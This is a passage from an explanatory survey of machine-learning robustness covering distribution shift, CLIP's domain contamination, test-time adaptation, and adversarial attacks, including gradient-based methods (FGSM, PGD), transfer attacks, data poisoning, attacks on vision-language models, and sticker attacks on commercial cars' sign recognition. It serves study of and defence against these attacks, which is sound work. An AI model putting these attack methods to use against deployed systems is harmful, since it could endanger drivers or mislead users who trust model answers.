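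The pattern was weaker for some artificial distortions and for the tumour slides in *WILDS*, and it sometimes almost disappeared in the tables that Liu and colleagues studied.

Where the line holds, models that score higher on the old test also score higher on the new one, but the gap shrinks slowly. On the ImageNet line, a model that scores 90% on the old test scores 10.3 points lower on the new one. Miller suspects that this drop is a property of the benchmark datasets and that new algorithms alone are unlikely to remove it.

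To tell whether a method does more than move a model along the line, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy that the line predicts from the old data.

Suppose a model scores 80% on the old ImageNet test and 68.6% on the new one, exactly on the line. A special training method then lowers its scores to 70% and 62%. The line predicts 57.5% on the new test for a model that scores 70% on the old one, so the effective robustness is 4.5 points even though the model got worse on both tests. The paper therefore also measures relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test, which here is −6.6 points. A useful method needs both measures to be positive. Of 204 models, only a few met that condition, and none had large values of both.

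### CLIP and the pictures it had already seen

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was far above the line. It learns from pictures and their captions on the web, and places both in a shared space where a picture lies close to text that describes it. To classify a photograph, it picks the category whose short description lies closest to the picture, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one version of CLIP, which scored 66.7% on the ordinary ImageNet test and 60.9% on the rebuilt one. The line predicts 53.9% on the rebuilt test, so the model's effective robustness was about 7 points. It also scored 46.1% on sketches of the ImageNet categories and 74.0% on a set of paintings, sculptures and other artworks, though that set has only 200 categories. Noise, blur and similar damage to the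 images still reduced its accuracy to 25.5%.

Researchers disagreed about the source of these gains. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), Alex Fang and colleagues traced them in 2022 to the mix of training pictures, not to the amount of data, the captions or the training objective. In 2023 some of Mayilvahanan's team removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. But removing near-copies of a test's pencil drawing of a violin may still leave thousands of pencil drawings of other things in the training data. The 2024 paper calls this domain contamination.

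To measure its effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a large collection of photographs with no drawings or paintings. They labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and 12,000 from standard tests, and used them to build classifiers that separate photographs from artistic renditions. At least 7.9% of a 200-million-picture version of LAION, about 16 million pictures, were renditions. Even after the 2023 clean-up, at least 6.4% were. The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million photographs, and on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets. These are the average accuracies:

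| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The ratio of the photographs-only model's accuracy to that of the model trained on a random sample stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures. The researchers infer that the ratio would also hold for larger datasets, which they didn't test.

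The photographs-only model still did much better than guessing. Some of this could be because its training set still contained renditions. The researchers set their classifier to be right for 98% of the pictures it accepted, so more than a million of the 57 million pictures could have been wrongly accepted. But some of the model's success probably did come from what it learned from photographs, because the more photographs a model had seen, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

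Some of CLIP's gains remained. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, ObjectNet and a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, the photographs-only model had the same effective robustness as one trained on ordinary web data. Contamination by renditions therefore can't explain CLIP's gains on unusual photographs. Those gains might still come from contamination by similar photographs, because the web contains far more odd viewpoints and cluttered rooms than ImageNet does, and nobody removed those from the training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard tests are too easy for large models, possibly because the models' training data overlap with the tests.

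### Distortions that no model had seen

One way to avoid contamination is to test models on kinds of images that hardly exist on the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs from 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs, in six artificial ways, each at five strengths. They compared 58 vision models, along with the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 19 people in a laboratory. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category.

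One large model, trained on LAION and then on ImageNet, fell from 99.8% accuracy on the undistorted pictures to 57.3% on the distorted ones. After further training on pictures with the same distortions, it averaged 87.7%. So about 30 of the 42 points it lost came from not having trained on the distortions. The other 12 or so points remained lost, presumably in part because the strongest distortions destroy most of the picture.

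The best single model scored 67.5%, GPT-4o 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. People averaged 47.0%. The best human score, 55.2%, combines different people, because each person saw only two of the distortions. The results by distortion are:

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles replaced by other pictures of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
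| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Covered with patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on distorted pictures, but the best models now roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and did much better on the other three. The size of the overall lead depends on the choice of distortions, and people might do better with more time.

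The models may also do better than people because they use different information. At the highest strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models identify some of these pictures from what remains of the background. This is the same shortcut as recognizing cows by the grass around them. The models' mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's.

### Adjusting a model while it is in use

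Test-time adaptation adjusts a model's predictions using the unlabelled cases it receives after release. A common version for CLIP makes many altered copies of each incoming picture, for example by cropping it, and keeps the ones on which the model is most confident. It then adjusts the text descriptions of the categories to lower the entropy, −Σ p·ln p, of the average prediction p, which makes that prediction more confident.

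Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 such methods under the same conditions and found that none was best for every kind of shift. CLIP without adaptation averaged 57.2% accuracy on four ImageNet variants (the rebuilt test, difficult photographs, artworks and sketches). The best method for these raised the average to 63.0%. It also raised accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test from 66.7% to 70.3%, so the gap shrank only from 9.5 to 7.3 points. On damaged pictures, the best method raised accuracy from 25.5% to 30.9%, but two others fell below 5%.

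Much of the benefit came from using more copies of the picture. Taking a vote among the model's confident predictions on these copies, without changing the model, reached 60.9% accuracy on the four variants. In a separate test of one method that does adjust the model, 20 rounds of adjustment instead of one raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long.

This kind of adaptation relies on confident predictions usually being right. Huang and colleagues found this to be broadly true in their tests, but it isn't true of every shift. When shape and background indicated different labels in the desert farm's photographs, the model was fairly confident and nearly always wrong, so making it more confident would not have helped.

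### Do models generalise better, or are fewer cases new to them?

A larger training set can lower a model's error in use just because fewer cases are unlike anything in the training data, even if the model is no better at handling unfamiliar cases. Better generalisation means a lower error on those unfamiliar cases.

The CLIP experiment mostly suggests that fewer cases were unfamiliar. Every rendition was a new kind of picture for the photographs-only model. Adding renditions to the training data reduced the model's relative disadvantage, but increasing the number of photographs more than tenfold did not.

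The LAION-C results offer some evidence of better generalisation. Two of the models tested were trained on LAION with the same method and differed mainly in size and in how finely they divide a picture. The larger one led by only 3.2 points on the ordinary ImageNet test (88.6% against 85.4%), but by 20.9 points on the new distortions (57.3% against 36.4%). The distortions were equally unfamiliar to both, so a difference in training pictures can't easily explain this. Among models trained only on ImageNet, two with almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test scored 19.9% and 33.2% on the distortions, so design and training procedure matter even when the training pictures are the same.

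These two sets of results are compatible because they involve different kinds of unfamiliar images. A distorted photograph of a dog still contains fragments of real fur and grass, which a better model can use, but a line drawing contains neither. Progress on distorted photographs is therefore weak evidence that models will improve on drawings, and even weaker evidence that they will improve on slides from a hospital that stains tissue differently.

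If developers know what kind of new data a model will face, adding examples of it to the training data is often easier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that anyone who needs to classify cartoons would do best to collect a few labelled cartoons, and in *WILDS* even one slide from the new hospital helped considerably. This doesn't help with cases that nobody foresaw, and adding more of the old examples doesn't fix a concept shift such as the one between California and Puerto Rico.

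## How do adversarial attacks work, and why are models open to them?

Unlike the shifts described so far, adversarial attacks deliberately target a model's weaknesses. An attacker can often find these weaknesses with the same kind of calculation that developers use to train the model.

### Setting a budget

An evasion attack alters an input to a finished model. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

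max over δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the budget, or the largest size allowed. Without a budget, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the model's new answer would be correct.

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, while many ImageNet models take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

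An l-infinity budget limits the largest change to any one number. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every number at once by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction. An l2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could spread the change across every number in a CIFAR-10 picture, moving each by about 2.3 steps, or concentrate it on a single number, moving it by half its range.

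These budgets roughly stand in for the requirement that a person would still judge the input correctly. Shifting a whole picture one pixel to the left can exceed an l-infinity budget, though hardly anyone would notice the change. Real attackers also have no reason to stay within a budget that researchers chose for convenience.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

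### Many small changes add up

Suppose a linear model multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker may change each number by 4/255, or about 0.0157.

To lower the score, the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and it moves by

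150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157 ≈ 2.4.

If the direction of each change is random instead, most of them cancel out. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157 ≈ 0.006.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a picture with a score of 1 has a 73% probability of being a cat. The attack lowers that to about 20%, while random noise of the same size typically changes it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

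This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range left the digits readable but raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, takes its place. It lists how fast the loss would rise if each number in the picture rose. In training, developers use a gradient to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture so that the loss rises. For small changes,

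ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x),

which is linear in δ. The best change within an l-infinity budget is therefore to move every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient calculation. When it could again change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range, it made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

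The linear approximation gets worse further from the original picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇ℓ(x)) ).

Here α is the step size. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to that limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

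In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard network with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The network classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 66.5% with a perturbation limit of 1/255, 3.7% with 3/255 and 0.7% with 8/255.

PGD also works against newer models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used it to reduce the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack.

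Evasion leaves the model unchanged, whereas in a poisoning attack someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns a faulty rule. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square, all labelled as speed limit signs. The finished model would pass an ordinary test but misread any stop sign with a yellow square on it. Poisoning requires some influence over the training data, while evasion requires only a way to submit inputs to the finished model. The rest of this section is about evasion.

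### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient, and many companies keep these secret. But the attacker can train a substitute model for the same task, attack that, and try the altered inputs on the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Attacks designed against one of the networks gave the combination an error rate of 87.9%, almost as high as the 91.1% from attacks designed against all twelve.

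Models of different designs can also make the same mistakes. When a neural network and a much simpler linear model both misclassified an image of a digit altered by an attack, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. This would be very unlikely if attacks exploited only random flaws, so the models must have learned something in common.

Transfer is less reliable than these results suggest, partly because the attacks had such a large budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD attacks transferred only weakly between ordinary classifiers, but better between adversarially trained ones, which had attacked inputs in their training data. A likely reason, according to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), is that adversarially trained models rely more on the visible parts of objects, which many other models also use.

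In tests on software that detects faked images, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that whether an attack made for one detector also fooled another depended strongly on what the two shared, such as their basic design or earlier training. An attacker who knows which public model a company started from therefore has an advantage.

### Are networks too linear?

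Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity makes networks open to attack. Developers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so networks may have the same weakness as the cat and dog model. The success of the one-step attack supports this theory. The theory also explains why training on random noise gives little protection, since such noise hardly ever lines up with the gradient. Networks trained on noisy digits still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong.

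But PGD is stronger than a one-step attack in practice. If networks were truly linear within the budget, one step would already be the best attack and PGD's extra steps would not help. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path from a picture to its attacked version crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, typically more than a path in a random direction did.

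The linear calculation also doesn't show that the attacker's 2.4 shift in the score is enough to change the answer. If cats usually scored 30 and dogs −30, the attack would fail. A full explanation needs to include why trained models separate the classes by so little compared with how far tiny changes to the input can move the score.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggest that pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that really do predict the answer. They define a feature f as any number calculated from the input, scaled to average zero. With answers of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

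E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

and robustly useful if it still predicts the answer after the worst change within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A fragile feature helps a model classify ordinary photographs but fails when someone deliberately alters it. Unlike the grass behind a cow, it may keep working on ordinary photographs taken anywhere. Models trained in the ordinary way use both fragile and robust features.

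To test this, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they picked one of the ten classes at random and used PGD, with an l2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the picture as that class. They then labeled the altered picture with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on only these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

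The second network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, even though its new training labels look random to a person. The only systematic link between the pictures and their labels was the tiny alterations, so these must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them.

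The alterations might have added a little visible evidence for the new label. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which they shifted every label to the next class on the list, so that altered cats were labelled "deer" and altered deer were labelled "dog". A network that learned from the visible content would call real cats deer and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

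This theory also explains transfer, because models trained on similar data will pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures from the second version. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the first network's attacks.

### Are all attacks based on real patterns?

The experiment proves only that some attacks use predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues used a method from Preetum Nakkiran, an earlier critic, to make attacks that fool one network but not other copies trained the same way. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks, the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. These attacks exploit flaws specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring the picture usually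 restored the correct answer.

To see how common such bugs are, they measured how much each successful attack changed the combined output of four other copies of the network, and compared this with the usual difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes. The change was less than a tenth of that difference for 64% of successful attacks with a budget of 1/255, 40% with 3/255, and only 0.2% with 8/255. So at 8/255, the budget most researchers use, nearly all successful PGD attacks exploit something the copies share. This could be a pattern in the data, but a flaw common to every network of that design would give the same result.

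Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the fragile features are informative in general. They made one set of pictures that kept only the features an ordinary network uses, and another that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. They then trained new models on each set by several methods. With ordinary training on labelled pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, the fragile features gave 65% of the accuracy of natural pictures. With contrastive learning, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, the fragile features gave only 7%, compared with 78% for the robust features. The fragile features may therefore be closer to shortcuts that suit one training method. This weakens the claim that they are as meaningful as ears or tails, but an attacker can exploit them either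 way.

Ilyas and colleagues' other main experiment has held up less well. They trained a network in the ordinary way on pictures altered to keep only robust features. Under an l2 attack of 0.5, it classified 21.9% of pictures correctly, while a network trained on unaltered pictures scored zero. This suggested that removing fragile features from the data could make a model robust. But when Crawford and colleagues tested such a network with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, it scored 2.0%, while an adversarially trained one scored 61.6%. They found that the network had still learned fragile features from the altered pictures.

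### Does robustness need more data?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a model can have enough data to be accurate but too little to be robust. In their main example, each class has an average value for every input, and each case adds random noise to those averages. With d inputs and suitable noise, one training case is enough for an ordinary error of 1% or less. For an l-infinity budget ε that isn't too small, robust learning needs about ε²·√d cases, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, whatever the training method.

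A simple example shows how noise in a model's weights can leave it open to attack. Suppose a linear model takes 10,000 inputs, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. If the model uses a single training case from the first class as its weights, new cases from that class score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the model is almost never wrong. But most of each weight is noise. On ordinary cases the noise largely cancels out, but an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all of them lower the score. Changing every input by 0.25 in this way lowers the score by about 10,200, enough to fool the model about half the time. If the developer instead averages four training cases from the first class, the noise in the weights halves. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the model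 is still nearly always right.

Some experimental evidence also supports this. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it withstood attacks on almost all of its training pictures. On new pictures, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack.

How much more data robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. When every input is either −1 or +1, as in a picture with only black and white pixels, rounding each altered input to the nearer value removes small changes, and robust learning needs hardly any more data than ordinary learning. That may be why robust accuracy on handwritten digits reached about 90% early on. The theory alone also can't explain the relabelling experiment, because if attacks only exploited noise left over from a small sample, a new network couldn't learn from them to recognise real cats. The two explanations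 are compatible, though, since a model that can't use fragile features gets less information from each picture and so needs more pictures.

### Overlapping features

Recent work looks for the weakness inside the network. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have units in a layer, by giving the features overlapping directions. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, then the network's reading of feature j is

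aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

Interference is the total amount that other features add to the reading for a feature such as "cat" because they overlap with it. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the interference stays small. But if 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 1. Small changes add up in the same way in the linear example, where the attacker changes pixels instead of features.

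*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found that in small artificial models, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, which they measured indirectly.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence. When a network had enough units to keep the classes separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer units, attacks worked, and how often they transferred from one network to another depended on the training data. Strongly correlated data led different networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of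 attacks transferred. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues forced CIFAR-10's ten classes through a layer of two units, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Superposition between the classes is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only cause, as they accept. Features in earlier layers may overlap too.

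Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. Most of the set looks like noise to a person. Because the set extends in nearly every dimension, any picture of a dog lies close to something the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250.

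This describes the weakness well but doesn't explain why training produces it. The two main measurements are also closely linked. The researchers sampled each set by starting from random noise and altering it until the network was confident. If the set lies close to every starting point, the samples will stay close to the noise and vary in nearly every dimension. So the number of dimensions may partly be another measure of how easy the network is to fool.

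### Average and worst-case failure

Natural data shift and adversarial attacks both give a model inputs that are rare or absent in its training distribution. The damage from natural shift is limited by how often difficult inputs occur, but an attacker can make every input difficult.

Schmidt and colleagues note that adversarial examples, like the reworded spam messages, can be too rare to affect an ordinary test score. In the cat and dog example, a random change would have to be more than 160 times its typical size to move the model's score by 1. The model could classify a billion randomly altered pictures correctly and still fail on most of them if an attacker chose the changes.

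Partial improvements also help less against attacks than against natural shift. If a developer fixes half of the faults that cause errors at a new hospital, the model will make fewer errors there. But if a thousand different changes to a picture would each fool the model, making it resist 999 of them doesn't raise its robust accuracy, because an attacker needs only the last one. Robustness to small changes also doesn't guarantee much under natural shift, since pictures from another hospital may differ by far more than 8/255 per pixel.

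## How serious are adversarial attacks outside the laboratory?

An attack's success rate, like a model's accuracy, can be lower in real use than in tests. Most of the attacks described so far alter a digital picture directly, and many target a model that the researchers run themselves. Someone attacking a car's vision system has to print the alteration, which the car's camera then records from changing distances and angles. The manufacturer also keeps the software secret, and one wrong answer from the model may not change what the car does.

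### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti and to work across many views of the sign. The classifier mislabeled the sign this way in all 15 photographs taken from fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone video shot from a car moving at up to 20 mph.

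The experiment didn't involve any car's own software, although the press widely covered the result as a danger to self-driving cars. The researchers built the classifier themselves and used its weights to design the stickers. They also cropped each picture by hand to show just the sign. With looser, partly random crops, the classifier was still wrong 90% of the time on average, but it gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen only 70% of the time.

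A car needs an object detector, which has to find a road sign in the whole scene before identifying it. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, several studies found that altered road signs did not yet pose a threat to detectors. But Eykholt and colleagues later fooled a detector with an improved version of their method.

### The same attacks on commercial cars

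Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the sign recognition systems of four borrowed or rented cars. They tested all but one of the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers don't reveal which car they left out or which result belongs to which car.

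Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign. They chose the three that had already worked in physical tests on models other than the ones they were designed for. The oldest is the detector version of the stop-sign stickers. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted those teams. They designed each attack against two public detectors and relied on it also working on the cars.

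One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two public detectors brought the total to 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
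|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful combinations involved a stop sign and the car that recognised both kinds of sign, and each worked all three times. That car was therefore more vulnerable to these attacks than the academic models had been. The attack with the highest published success rate failed on all four cars, although its designers had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car.

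With only three attempts per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every time in one case out of eight. But the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 attempts, so it's unlikely that many of them work often under these conditions.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found that some cars' systems keep a sign in memory until the car has passed its position, which is one likely reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign every time.

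To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. An appearing attack, which makes a car detect a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. Suppose there are m such moments and fᵢ is the chance that the attack works at moment i. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are

hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ).

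Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments. An attack that hides an object must work at all five, so it succeeds 3% of the time. An attack that makes a false object appear has to work only once, so it succeeds 97% of the time. Earlier studies averaged the success rate over video frames, which would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues used these measures to re-examine the published attacks on public models. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the 2018 attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It almost always worked beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. On the new measure, its success rate was 6.6%, while the 2019 attack's rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and the 2022 attack's from 47.5% to 5.2%. When the attacks had to transfer to six other models, their average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%,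 which is much closer to the result on the cars.

The new measures also change which type of attack appears stronger. The 2019 paper proposed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames. With memory taken into account, the appearing attack is stronger, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack. When the attacks have to transfer to other models, the figures are 64.2% and 12.4%.

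Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory. The formula's assumption that moments are independent is also doubtful. On the cars, each combination worked either every time or never, so an attack that works at one moment probably tends to work at the next. If so, the formula overstates how hard hiding is.

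The exact figures also depend on how long a car needs to memorise a sign. The tests showed only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. If a car needs the full second and travels at 30 mph, their formula gives the 2018 attack a success rate of about 15% instead of 6.6%.

The low speed probably helped the cars that had memory. A car that can read a sign from 30 metres away has about 13 seconds to do so at 5 mph, but about 2 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any one second, it hides the sign for the whole approach about 25% of the time at 5 mph and about 80% of the time at 30 mph. The results on the roof may therefore understate the risk on a normal road.

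Wang and colleagues didn't try appearing attacks on the cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team with some of the same members, reports an appearing attack using images that look to people like logos or graffiti. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on two commercial cars and two kinds of sign. This fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, though the two studies also used different attack methods.

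### Do real attackers need gradients?

A vandal who wants to hide a stop sign can put a bag over it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who include staff from Meta and the security company Norton, make a similar argument about computer security. They argue that attackers weigh effort and expense against gains, and that simple tricks usually work well enough.

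Apruzzese's team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides for a later talk, Apruzzese says they found no evidence in the database of real incidents caused by adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a victim may never learn why a system failed.

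Their better evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated the most common targets, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) or cropping it (20), and some had left the logo out.

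The other 4,500 or so pages were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Data shift therefore accounted for about 98% of the uncertain pages the researchers checked.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how an attacker made a given page. Their sample also includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A very successful attack would make the detector classify the page as legitimate with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts.

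The researchers also describe how Facebook fights spam. Before a model judges a post's content, other checks look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, so it is hard to attack the content model by sending it thousands of slightly different posts, a method many research papers assume attackers can use.

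But systems with several parts can still fail. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners, two security experts, used only 320 queries but didn't finish until day 42, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. One person working alone came third, with 608 queries in 12 days. Researchers often judge how hard an attack is by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time and expertise.

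Later work on security software partly supports the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that intruders normally can't see the gradients of network-monitoring software or query it freely. It repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' point that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to escape detection. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the ones that work best.

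The argument therefore concerns attackers' methods and doesn't show that attacks are rare. A phishing page with a blurred logo that people still recognise is an adversarial example, however its maker found it. A model that resists tiny pixel changes may still fail on that page.

### When the change has to be invisible

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, accept that simpler tricks have usually been enough for attackers, but argue that new uses of AI change this. People now ask vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether a news photograph is real or which product to buy. The user sees the same picture as the model and might notice a simple trick such as a covered logo, but a faint alteration gives the user no reason to doubt the answer.

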